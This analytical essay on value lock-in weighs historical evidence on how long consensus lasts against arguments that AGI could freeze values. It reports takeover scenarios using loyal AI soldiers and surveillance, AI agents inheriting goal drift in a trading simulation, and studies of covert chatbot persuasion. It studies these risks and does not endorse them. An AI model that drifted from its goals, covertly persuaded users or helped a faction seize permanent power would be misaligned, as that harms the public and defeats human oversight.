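Age alone can also be a poor guide. A rule from Pierre-Simon Laplace, which Ord connects to the Lindy effect, gives something that has survived n trials a 1 in n + 2 chance of failing the next one. If each year counts as a trial, the rule gives Britain a 1 in 195 chance of giving up its rejection of slavery next year. This is far too high, because we know much more about slavery than how long ago Britain abolished it. The rule is better suited to cases where we know only how old something is.

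### Memorable failures and expert forecasts

Histories of prediction tend to collect spectacular mistakes and leave out agreements so secure that nobody thought to ask whether they would last. Europeans, for example, stopped executing people for witchcraft in the late eighteenth century and have not resumed, but no well-known forecast predicted this. These histories may also leave out brief agreements that people have since forgotten, so it is unclear whether the selection makes consensus look more or less durable than it is.

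Old forecasts, such as Bell's remark about the last radical generation, are hard to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that many were too imprecise to judge, and that the information needed to check them may be missing or unreliable.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided both problems by collecting precise forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. His project ran for almost twenty years and led to a book in 2005. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* describes how participants rated the likelihood of each of three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10. The outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

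In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, experts struggled to forecast events in their own subject better than people from other fields, or better than a simple rule that assumed events would happen as often as in the past. Many readers concluded that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock and colleagues reject this reading, and point out that the book had no data on whether forecasts more than five years ahead are futile.

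A small set of forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years has since been scored. Some were about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and others were about which borders would change. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a perfect forecast gets 0 and always answering 50 per cent gets 0.25.

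Specialists in nuclear weapons averaged 0.034 on the nuclear questions, while the other forecasters averaged 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, not a significant difference. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew two and a half times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, so these results are tentative.

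Changes in shared values, like changes in borders, are probably harder to foresee than the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that wants a bomb usually needs reactors or centrifuges, which specialists can look for years in advance. Changes in values have fewer early signs, though one is a gap between young and old in surveys. Secularization theorists could point to such gaps, which may be why the newer version of their theory is easier to test than Fukuyama's.

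*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) tested predictions about attitudes more directly. In spring 2020, 86 teams of social scientists forecast American trends month by month for a year, choosing from 12 measures that included party support, political polarization and racial bias. On average, their forecasts were no more accurate than those of 802 members of the public or of simple statistical rules, such as extending the past average or trend. Teams were more accurate if they had expertise in the subject and used simpler models. The test was unusually hard because it covered the first year of the pandemic.

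If social scientists have trouble predicting attitudes one year ahead, their forecasts of worldwide agreement in fifty years deserve little weight, as do confident forecasts of what will replace today's values. But failed forecasts do not show that values are unstable, because experts would also fail if they kept predicting changes that never came.

### Whether people underestimate change in themselves

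People may expect today's values to last partly because they expect their own values to last. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) is named after people's tendency to underestimate how much they will change in the future. The paper uses surveys of more than 19,000 adults about their personalities, values and preferences.

Quoidbach and colleagues recruited 2,717 people through a television show's website. Each person rated ten basic values as they held them at the time, and either as they had held them ten years earlier or as they expected to hold them ten years later. Guo and Spina later borrowed this method. Quoidbach and colleagues compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds expected over the next decade with the change that 40-year-olds recalled over the last one. People expected less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller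 at older ages but still present among people over 50.

The older group may have exaggerated how much they had changed. To test this for personality, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate survey that had questioned 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. They measured how closely two sets of answers matched, with 1 meaning no change. The survey's two sets of answers scored 0.52. In the researchers' own study, people's present and recalled personalities scored 0.51, and their present and predicted personalities scored 0.65. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little.

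Jarrett (2013) pointed out in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the study had no such check for values. Guo and Spina's comparison of students gives another reason to suspect faulty memory. The British and Chinese students expected almost the same amount of change in their values and differed mainly in how much they recalled. Guo and Spina traced the difference to how distant the past felt to each group.

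The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, reported by the journalist David Berreby. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of changing each of five things: her favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and her best friend. Her best guess for each is "no change". Yet she should expect two changes, and if the items are independent, she has a 92 per cent chance of at least one. Her answers would wrongly suggest that she expects to stay the same.

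A similar problem affects values. Someone who thinks security could become either more or less important to her may have no better prediction than that her rating of it will stay the same. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they expected to change. These people also expected less change than they recalled, but the question was not specifically about values.

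Following the same people over time is a better test. Harris and Busseri (2019) did this in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, using data from 2,390 Americans who were each interviewed three times over about 18 years. Of these, 38 per cent correctly predicted how much their life satisfaction would change, 26 per cent expected too much change and 36 per cent too little. They concluded that most people were either accurate or expected too much change.

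Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same survey. They objected that Harris and Busseri had relied on averages, which they compared to measuring the average height of all the elevators in a skyscraper, which hardly changes as each elevator goes up and down. In their own analysis, individuals underestimated the change in their satisfaction by about 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This error is small, and some of it may be due to people answering the same question inconsistently, which makes them appear to have changed.

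Research on personality also gives reason for caution about values. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans, who rated personality as more stable over a lifetime than nearly every other characteristic. Long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries showed that personality changes about as much as income, health or self-esteem, and often more. People seemed to make this mistake only about personality, so they may not misjudge their values in the same way.

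Even if people underestimate how much their own values will change, a consensus depends on the average view across a society. It can last while many people change their minds, provided the changes offset each other. It can also end without anyone changing their mind, as young people with different views replace older ones. The tendency to underestimate one's own future change, called the end-of-history illusion, might explain why people in every period feel that their values are settled, but it does not show how quickly societies change.

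### Whether today's consensus would change without AI

How well the past supports the claim that today's values would change without AI depends on which values are involved and over what period.

The evidence that consensus tends not to last is strongest for broad political and economic arrangements. Several parties sincerely agreed on the mixed economy, but their agreement broke up within a generation. Agreement on liberal democracy may be breaking up too. The conditions that unsettled earlier arrangements are still present, since new voters come of age every year, technology is changing quickly, and China is a richer rival than the Soviet Union ever was.

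Support for individual freedom is a less suitable example because there is little worldwide consensus to preserve. Countries already disagree about it and have been moving apart on some questions. A lock-in by one government or alliance could still preserve the views of its own elite.

The ban on slavery is different because it is narrow and few powerful groups would gain from lifting it. Nothing in its history suggests it will end soon, so an AI system that enforced it would probably change little in the coming decades.

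The length of the period matters even more than the choice of value. Over fifty years, the lowest of the three hazard estimates above gives a consensus a 94 per cent chance of surviving, and the highest gives it 7 per cent. The historical cases therefore cannot show whether a typical consensus of today would outlast the people who now hold it. Over a thousand years, even the lowest estimate gives only a 27 per cent chance of survival, so eventual change is more likely than not.

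A consensus has at least even odds of lasting a million years only if its chance of ending in any given year is below about one in 1.4 million. No historical agreement has lasted long enough to show whether the chance can fall that low. If values can settle on their own, as MacAskill's roulette wheel does, some present agreements might last that long without help from AI, and a few thousand years of records cannot rule this out.

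## How advanced AI could remove the causes of value change

Earlier agreements broke down because of new generations, new technology, foreign rivals, hidden dissent, sudden shocks and boredom with the consensus. In the Forethought report that defines value lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to remove most of these causes. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and let it defend itself.

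Such an institution would have to store its values without losing information, keep its AI systems acting on those values, and survive its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storage and survival solid. They are less certain that the AI systems would keep acting on those values, because they cannot rule out every way a system's goals might drift.

### Stored values and an AI constitution

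A written constitution preserves words better than meanings. The US Supreme Court, for example, reversed its position on segregation even though the constitutional text it was interpreting had not changed. A text also records too little of what its writers thought to settle many later questions. The Bible doesn't mention gene editing, and its writers can no longer be asked about it.

With AGI, an institution could store a mind as well as a text. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing an AI system that has spent a long time asking the founders how their principles apply to difficult cases. Another option is an emulation, a working computer copy of a particular person's brain.

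Computers can protect such a record by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption between checks. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupt is about 1 in 3,400. With five it is about 1 in 100,000, and each further pair of copies makes it roughly thirty times smaller. Because the copies have to fail independently, the institution would keep them far enough apart that no single earthquake or meteorite could destroy them all.

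MacAskill describes how a dominant power could use AGI to enforce a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, then put AI police and soldiers under the AGI's authority. The working systems would keep learning, so the government would regularly load an original copy to check that they had not drifted. MacAskill compares consulting this copy to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

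Suppose the constitution forbids hereditary rule, and two centuries later a president wants her clone to succeed her. The government could start up several copies of the original AGI, give each one the facts in a different order, and ask whether a clone counts as an heir. If they all gave the same answer, the ruling would come from copies that two centuries of politics had not influenced.

An AGI that accurately stored a society's values could provide a check on reinterpretation that Confucian China lacked. But a ruler who controlled every copy of the AGI could edit it, as the first Ming emperor edited the *Mencius*. Accurate storage therefore preserves values only if nobody has both the power and the wish to change them.

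### Generations that are never replaced

Fukuyama told Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that without generational turnover "you'd never have social change". He thinks Fidel Castro and Francisco Franco both long outlived what should have been the end of their political lives, and he fears that longer lifespans would let a whole generation do the same. He wonders how many of his own attitudes merely reflect when he was born. The surveys of religion and self-expression support his view.

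AGI might speed up medical research enough to end aging, and digital minds would not age at all. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to copy his mind, or train an AGI to imitate him closely, and had staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with these copies. He would then have had no successor to denounce him, as Khrushchev did.

Evidence is mixed on how much leaders' deaths matter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose analysis indicates that without aging the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be right if most dictators lose power to coups and revolts while still fit to rule, and death matters mainly in the few regimes that survive those dangers.

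Long life alone does not keep anyone's values the same, because people change their minds. MacAskill expects that they may one day be able to prevent this. A digital person could edit the code that holds their preferences, and a religious zealot might choose to have a faith that no evidence could shake.

Rulers could also allow one generation to replace another but choose the values of each new one. MacAskill expects most new minds to be AI systems whose designers select their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictatorship of such citizens would not need secret police, because they would sincerely support it, and they would not grow bored with it unless they were designed to. This is much more speculative for children than for software. Developers can already copy software exactly, but nobody knows how to give a child a chosen set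 of political beliefs.

### Governments that do not need their people

According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, a revolt can succeed because soldiers, police or officials join the rebels or stand aside, or because the rebels are strong enough to win even though the government's supporters stay loyal. If loyal AI systems did all the essential work, such defections could not happen, and a large enough government advantage in force would keep rebels from winning without them.

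Replacing human soldiers and officials with AI would break the connection between hidden dissent and revolution in Kuran's model. Crowds could bring down the East German government because it depended on soldiers and officials who had their own doubts and their own thresholds for turning against it. If AI systems ran the army and the power stations, the government would still function even if nine in ten people protested openly.

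Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also consider having one loyal AGI watch each person at all times, though they think this goes far beyond what stability requires. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person would cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion would cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After a hundredfold fall, which would take 8 to 26 years at those rates, watching everyone would cost about $7 trillion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of current world output.

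Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would probably need to control only access to powerful weapons and unauthorised travel into space. It might tolerate free speech, because citizens could not threaten it whatever they believed. They are less sure about cybersecurity, since a centralised world might be vulnerable to a single attack that a divided one would survive.

### One dominant power, or secure borders

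Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies destroyed it. Outside pressure can also change a society without an invasion. Japan had almost completely given up guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and its government soon began using them again. A world government or a single dominant power would face no comparable outside pressure.

AGI might produce such a power. Karnofsky thinks that a few months' head start in developing AI that automates research could amount to a lead of several centuries in science and technology. The rest of the world would then face whoever held that lead much as the Aztecs faced the Spanish, but with a far larger gap in technology.

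Several powers might also remain, each secure within its own borders, if defence became much easier than attack. New weapons eventually overcame the advantage that castles and trenches gave defenders. Forethought's *Better Futures* considers it more likely than not that star systems would be easier to defend than to conquer, because defenders could see an attack coming from light-years away and surround themselves with dust, which is destructive to anything travelling near the speed of light.

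However, MacAskill notes there that secure borders would not keep out ideas. In 1989, revolution spread from Poland to Romania without an invasion, so countries safe from conquest could still change one another's values.

Rival governments could also agree on a treaty and build AI systems to enforce it in both countries. Each side would have to verify that the other's military AI would uphold the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of how such systems work internally.

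### The end of invention

New technology has often favoured new values. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, while printing helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when people or machines have invented nearly everything important. MacAskill expects it to weaken well before then, as fewer discoveries remain.

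Nobody knows how far away that point is. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution does not need to wait for it, because a new technology is unlikely to give a powerless group enough advantage to overtake an institution that already has unlimited loyal AI workers. This seems right about armies but less so about ideas. The printing press changed what many of the Pope's own subjects believed without giving Protestants a bigger army than his.

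Natural disasters would be a smaller problem. The main global danger from a large asteroid or volcanic eruption is that dust would block sunlight and kill crops, but AI systems running on nuclear power could operate without either. Economic crises are harder to rule out. MacAskill expects advanced AI to forecast well enough that leaders would rarely lose power through a mistake, but some crises might be impossible to predict.

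### Lock-in escape velocity

No government could remove all these causes at once, but MacAskill argues that it would not have to. He calls his reason "lock-in escape velocity". He imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to find ways to stay for another 20, and then use the 20 to secure another 40. The name comes from the idea in aging research that a person could live indefinitely if medicine extended their life expectancy faster than they aged, even if no existing treatment stopped aging altogether.

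In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill adds that entrenchment can deepen without anyone planning it. A group might at first protect only its own position, then later use that position to lock in particular laws or values.

The mathematics is that of a falling hazard rate. Suppose a government has a 20 per cent risk of losing control in its first period, 10 per cent in the next, 5 per cent in the one after that, and so on. Its chance of surviving every period is

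0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65.

The chance of lasting indefinitely is about 65 per cent because the later risks are so small that even infinitely many of them add up to little. If the risk instead stays at 20 per cent in every period, the chance of lasting ten periods is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

| Risk of losing control | Survives 3 periods | Survives 10 | Survives 1,000 | Lasts forever |
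|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every period | 51% | 11% | Almost none | 0% |
| 20% divided by the number of the period (20%, 10%, 6.7%, …) | 67% | 54% | 22% | 0% |
| 20%, halving every period | 68% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the middle row the risk keeps falling toward zero, yet the government still loses control eventually. Forethought gives the general condition. If h(t) is the hazard at time t, the chance of surviving to that time is

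S(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds).

This stays above zero forever only if the total hazard over all future time is finite, which requires the hazard to fall faster than 1/t.

MacAskill's story of doubling terms does not meet this condition on its own. Suppose each term is twice as long as the last, but the risk of losing control during a term is always 20 per cent. The yearly risk then roughly halves from one term to the next, as escape velocity seems to require, but the government has only an 11 per cent chance of completing ten terms, or about 10,000 years, and no chance of lasting forever. Lasting lock-in requires each term to be both longer and much safer than the one before.

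The decline also has to continue. If the risk halved as in the bottom row but stopped falling at 1 per cent per period, the chance of surviving 100 periods would be about 25 per cent, and it would keep shrinking. No one could tell early on which kind of government they lived under, because the lower two rows differ by only one percentage point after three periods. There is no historical example of the required pattern. Even in the pre-modern states that Scheffer and his colleagues studied, the risk of collapse levelled off but did not fall.

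### Whether AI systems would keep their goals

Nearly all these mechanisms need AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their owners intend. Researchers have not solved the problem of building such systems, which they call the alignment problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that anyone seeking lock-in would face an easier version of it. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and the systems would not have to match their owners' values exactly. A dominant institution could also spend decades testing them without pressure from competitors. But an actor may need well-aligned AI to become dominant, while it still has competitors.

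If alignment fails completely, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge. The usual rise and fall of human values would not continue in that case either.

A system that starts with the right goals might still lose them. AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning can change the concepts that define its goals. For example, a system told to protect "the family" would have to decide what that meant once people could have children with three genetic parents. To prevent such changes, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose frequent resets to a tested version, supervision by copies that have learned less, and majority votes among copies with slightly different experience. But votes remove only random errors, so they would not help if one persuasive argument misled every copy in the same way.

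*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) shows a related problem in existing systems. In its simulation, AI agents traded stocks for a fictional hedge fund and had to maximise its profits. Recent models mostly held to this goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from weaker agents that had already drifted, and could see what those agents had done, they often drifted too. Resets would help, since a fresh copy would not have seen this history. But an institution that operated for centuries would constantly have to pass records from one system to the next.

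Systems that redesign themselves are a harder case. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI that improves AI, notes that formal results on goal preservation apply only to idealised agents. If a new version of a system chooses its own successors, researchers must recheck any guarantee they established for the old version. Researchers don't yet know whether goals survive long sequences of such changes in real systems.

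In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that an AGI would keep its values in a separate module that the rest of its learning left untouched. Humans do not appear to store their values this way, and people's values change over a lifetime. This objection is serious if a single AGI is left to learn for a thousand years, but weaker if an institution keeps restarting an unchanged copy.

An institution that feared drift enough could avoid most new situations by halting technology and forbidding philosophy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a society on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate in this way. But a government with rivals could not safely stop inventing until it had dominated or disarmed them.

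### Values that run out of answers

Even a perfectly stored value may not settle every new question. The founders who banned hereditary rule may never have thought about clones, so there may be no fact about what they would have said. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's observation that rules for interpreting other rules are also written in general terms, and so need interpretation themselves. The paper recommends supplementing an AI system's principles with human decisions about a varied set of cases. These decisions would reduce the uncertainty, but people can record them only for cases they think of.

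An experiment with current models shows that rules still leave room for interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five AI models judged scenarios under 56 rules. On average the models read the rules broadly, but most gave a narrow reading to a rule about being ethical and avoiding toxicity. For a significant number of rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in some scenarios.

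A government could end such disagreements by using a single model, whose rulings might be perfectly consistent. But the government's choice of model would settle what the constitution means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that language models tend to reduce a contested term to one reading. The paper mentions the legal puzzle of whether an ambulance breaks a ban on vehicles in a park. When a human court decides such a case, it ideally gives public reasons that people can criticise, and later courts can limit the ruling. A permanent AI judge could therefore give a value a more definite meaning than it ever had for the people who agreed on it.

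This threatens the faithfulness of lock-in more than its stability. A value can last even if its answers to new questions are arbitrary, but anyone who tried to preserve today's values this way might preserve something that people today would not recognise.

### Who would want to do it

Rulers have often tried to eliminate rival beliefs. MacAskill gives the example of the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 people, and Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. He expects rulers with better tools to try again, and he expects longer lives to give them a selfish reason to keep power for longer.

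Karnofsky also argues that the risk is asymmetric, because an open society can become locked at any time but a locked one cannot reopen. If the chance of lock-in were 5 per cent a century, the cumulative chance would reach 64 per cent after 20 centuries. However, an open society might also learn to protect itself. If its risk of lock-in fell fast enough, it would have a chance of staying open forever, by the same arithmetic that gives a dictatorship a 65 per cent chance of lasting forever. Forethought suggests a similar process, in which a one-month pause in AI development gives leaders time to see that they need a longer one.

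It is doubtful that anyone would have both the wish and the power to lock in values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that almost nobody may want an institution that they could not change later. They think getting rival powers to agree would be a bigger obstacle than cost. Hanson mainly doubts that anyone would have the power. He thinks MacAskill's takeover scenario works only if one AI system improves so suddenly that it leaves everyone else behind, which he considers unlikely. He adds that over about a billion years, even a power that ruled Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations.

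Hanson also thinks that trying to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill would like a long period of reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, with limits on competition between countries. An authority strong enough to enforce those limits might be strong enough to fix its own values permanently.

Karnofsky called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said he was far from confident in it. As alternatives to lock-in, he suggests that military competition might continue and fill the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, or that people might deliberately protect diversity and keep the future unpredictable. Continued competition would lead to a predictable set of values, but probably not those of any present-day consensus.

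### AI as the next shock

Industrialization and the internet both helped to unsettle earlier agreements, and AGI would probably be a larger shock than either. This is a strong reason to expect AI to break up today's agreements before anyone can preserve them.

Under the hazard estimates in the previous section, the chance that a consensus survives a century ranges from under 1 per cent to 88 per cent. If AGI made all the causes of change act ten times as fast, the same range would apply to a single decade. Values might not speed up along with technology, since people may still need a lifetime to abandon the beliefs they grew up with. But digital minds could think and reproduce much faster than humans, so they might not share this limit.

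MacAskill replies that constant change in the past need not continue, just as a roulette wheel does not spin forever. He accepts that rapid AI progress could bring dangerous weapons and highly persuasive new ideologies, but thinks these threats would push those in power to protect themselves. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman similarly argue that if AI packed decades of wars and shifts of power into a year or two, human leaders would need far more stable institutions just to survive and stay in office.

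This reply explains how turmoil could lead to lock-in, but it doesn't show that today's consensus would be what gets locked in. The values people hold during the most rapid change are a poor guide to which values will last. Those that survive a violent transition may be the winners' values or new ones that the transition produced. The agreements of the 2020s would have a good chance of lasting only if powerful actors secured them early, or if the change was gradual enough for them to survive it.

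The time available may be short. In 2025 MacAskill cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave AGI, on one definition, a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. AI has advanced quickly since then, which makes the earlier dates more plausible. But the forecasts and recent progress are evidence only about when the shock of AGI might come. Faster progress leaves less time to preserve an agreement and less time for it to collapse on its own.

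### Freezing a consensus or imposing one faction's values

Suppose all the major powers sign a treaty against slavery and build AI systems to enforce it forever. They would be locking in a consensus that already exists. Now suppose a general uses AI soldiers to seize the world's most powerful country, conquers the others and makes his religion compulsory. He would be imposing one faction's values, whether or not most people agreed with them.

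Both could count as value lock-in, but the failed forecasts are much more relevant to the treaty, because its long-run effect depends on whether governments would otherwise have brought slavery back. The general's conquest changes history whether or not the earlier consensus was stable. The technical argument also applies more easily to the general, because a single faction can give its AI systems one set of instructions, while a large alliance must first agree on what its shared values mean.

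The difference may be hard to see in practice. Most governments could sign a constitution that required AI to "protect democracy", because most people approve of the word, even under one-party rule. Whoever trained the AI that interpreted the constitution would decide whether democracy required rival parties.

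## Whether today's language models hold values still

Locking in values with AGI would take a deliberate effort, but ordinary chatbots might hold values still without anyone intending it. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from people's writing and repeats common views to its users. They may adopt those views and write them down, and developers then train the next model on that text. If each round makes popular views more popular, the range of opinion could shrink.

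In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with a mathematical model, simulations and records of real chats. They use "lock-in" more loosely than Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do, to mean that a set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent, whether or not anyone powerful holds it.

### How an echo can outweigh evidence

In the mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number, each from a steady supply of noisy but unbiased measurements. On their own, they would all eventually find the right answer. But they also consult an AI that forms its estimate by combining theirs, and they treat its estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions. They therefore count those opinions twice and report more confident estimates back to the AI. In the next round, they count the same opinions again.

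Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group settles on a wrong answer if

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

and finds the right one otherwise. Above this threshold, the confidence that comes from echoes grows exponentially, while the confidence that comes from measurements grows only in proportion to time. Errors in the first few measurements become fixed, and later evidence hardly counts.

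In a group of 100 people, weights just above 0.1 in both directions, from people to the AI and from the AI to each person, are enough for the group to go wrong. With a million people, weights just above 0.001 would be enough. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The threshold is also much harder to reach if the AI averages its users' opinions instead of adding up their confidence. If it gave all of them together the weight of a single person, the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

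The proof shows that the final belief will be wrong, but not by how much. It also concerns a question with a true answer. No measurement can reveal whether obedience matters more than independence, so the model applies to values only by analogy.

In the simulations, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debate forum. In each round, these simulated people consulted an "authority", the same model summarising what they had just said, and then updated their opinions. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two opposite positions. One topic was whether the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring when ill, and the average opinion on it moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. The group ended near one extreme on all four topics tested.

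The simulated people were told to trust the authority and never received new evidence. Real people also listen to friends, preachers and newspapers, so the simulations show that the loop can occur among language models but not how strong it would be among humans.

### A year of real conversations

The usage data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted 5.4 million concepts from these conversations and grouped specific concepts under general ones in a tree. To measure diversity, they took pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both, with larger branches meaning more diverse messages. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

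The researchers expected diversity to fall over time. It fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. They also expected the trend to turn downward whenever a version trained on newer human data replaced an older one, and it did at all three replacements they could test. A sudden turn is better evidence than a gradual decline because most other influences on what people write about change slowly.

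The result was weaker in an analysis of the most active 1 per cent of users that controlled for who was writing, when, and in what language. Diversity fell after replacements on all six versions of the measure, but the fall was statistically significant on only two. The main results table gives the direction and significance of each change but not its size, so it does not show whether the loss was large enough to matter.

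A new version may also change what people use a chatbot for, which could narrow their messages without affecting their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues write that "we aren't yet certain why there are such drops". The measure tracks topics rather than opinions, so if a thousand users all began to argue about abortion, it would record a loss of diversity even if they disagreed with one another completely. A year of chats also cannot show that any change will last, which lock-in requires.

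### Sharing a model and retraining it

Other mathematical work suggests that the loop may matter less than how many people use the same model. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) assumes that each writer's final style is a mixture of their preferred style and the AI's. If the AI's share is λ for everyone, the difference between two writers shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size, because the AI's contribution is the same for both and cancels out. At λ = 0.8, a fifth of the original difference remains, whether or not developers retrain the AI on what the writers produce.

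In this model, retraining moves the shared style toward a weighted average of the writers' own preferences, and the AI's original style eventually has no influence. The theory is about style and takes people's preferences as fixed, but if values worked the same way, retraining would help AI keep up with people who changed their minds.

Thejaswi and colleagues also show that personalised models can preserve differences between writers. However, personalisation may slow changes in each person's values. In Tomašev and colleagues' equations, assistants pull users toward the values they held in the past. A user with the default settings lags 40 time steps behind a steadily changing society, compared with 20 steps without an assistant. If the assistant updated its picture of the user five times as fast, the lag would be 24 steps.

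### Whether chatbots change minds

All these theories assume that AI substantially affects what its users think. It clearly can change their opinions when someone instructs it to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults for experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with an AI. Conversations in which the AI tried to persuade them lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by about 12 points. In a follow-up with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a month.

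But few people ask a chatbot to argue with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept the unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

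| What the chatbot did | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Argued covertly for eight weeks | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| Argued openly in one conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert arguments had little effect largely because users encountered them in only two or three conversations on average over the eight weeks. After five weeks only a third had seen basic income mentioned, so Velez and colleagues added economics news and suggested topics to every user's home page. Even then, 40 per cent of users never saw it mentioned. The comparison also favours the open conversation, because participants gave their opinions immediately after it, before the effect could fade.

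This is the best evidence so far that covert persuasion is hard in ordinary use. But the study tested only one policy, which the chatbot could raise at most once per relevant session. An AI that leaned slightly one way on hundreds of subjects would have many more opportunities to influence people. The study also lasted only eight weeks, while values usually change over decades.

Writing tools may have more influence because they offer opinions while a person is forming a sentence. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reprints the abstract of a March 2026 paper on two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues while an AI suggested sentence completions that favoured one side. Their opinions moved toward that side, and most did not notice the bias. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete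 doesn’t just change how you write*, even people who accepted none of the suggestions changed their views, and warning them made no difference.

Warnings did reduce persuasion in another experiment, with 2,144 Americans. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct beliefs about economic policy that most academic economists reject. It was less persuasive if people had first read that its training data favoured the party they opposed. Warnings may work better when they appeal to party loyalty. If so, a model with a partisan reputation would mostly influence people who already agreed with it.

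AI can also weaken long-held beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average for at least two months. This persuasive ability could break up a consensus or preserve it, depending on which arguments a model gives.

### Whether AI makes people more alike

AI can make people's writing more alike without changing what they believe. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to an AI. The essays of people who let the AI write much of the text were unusually similar, and the share of these essays that took no side was 69 per cent higher than among people without AI.

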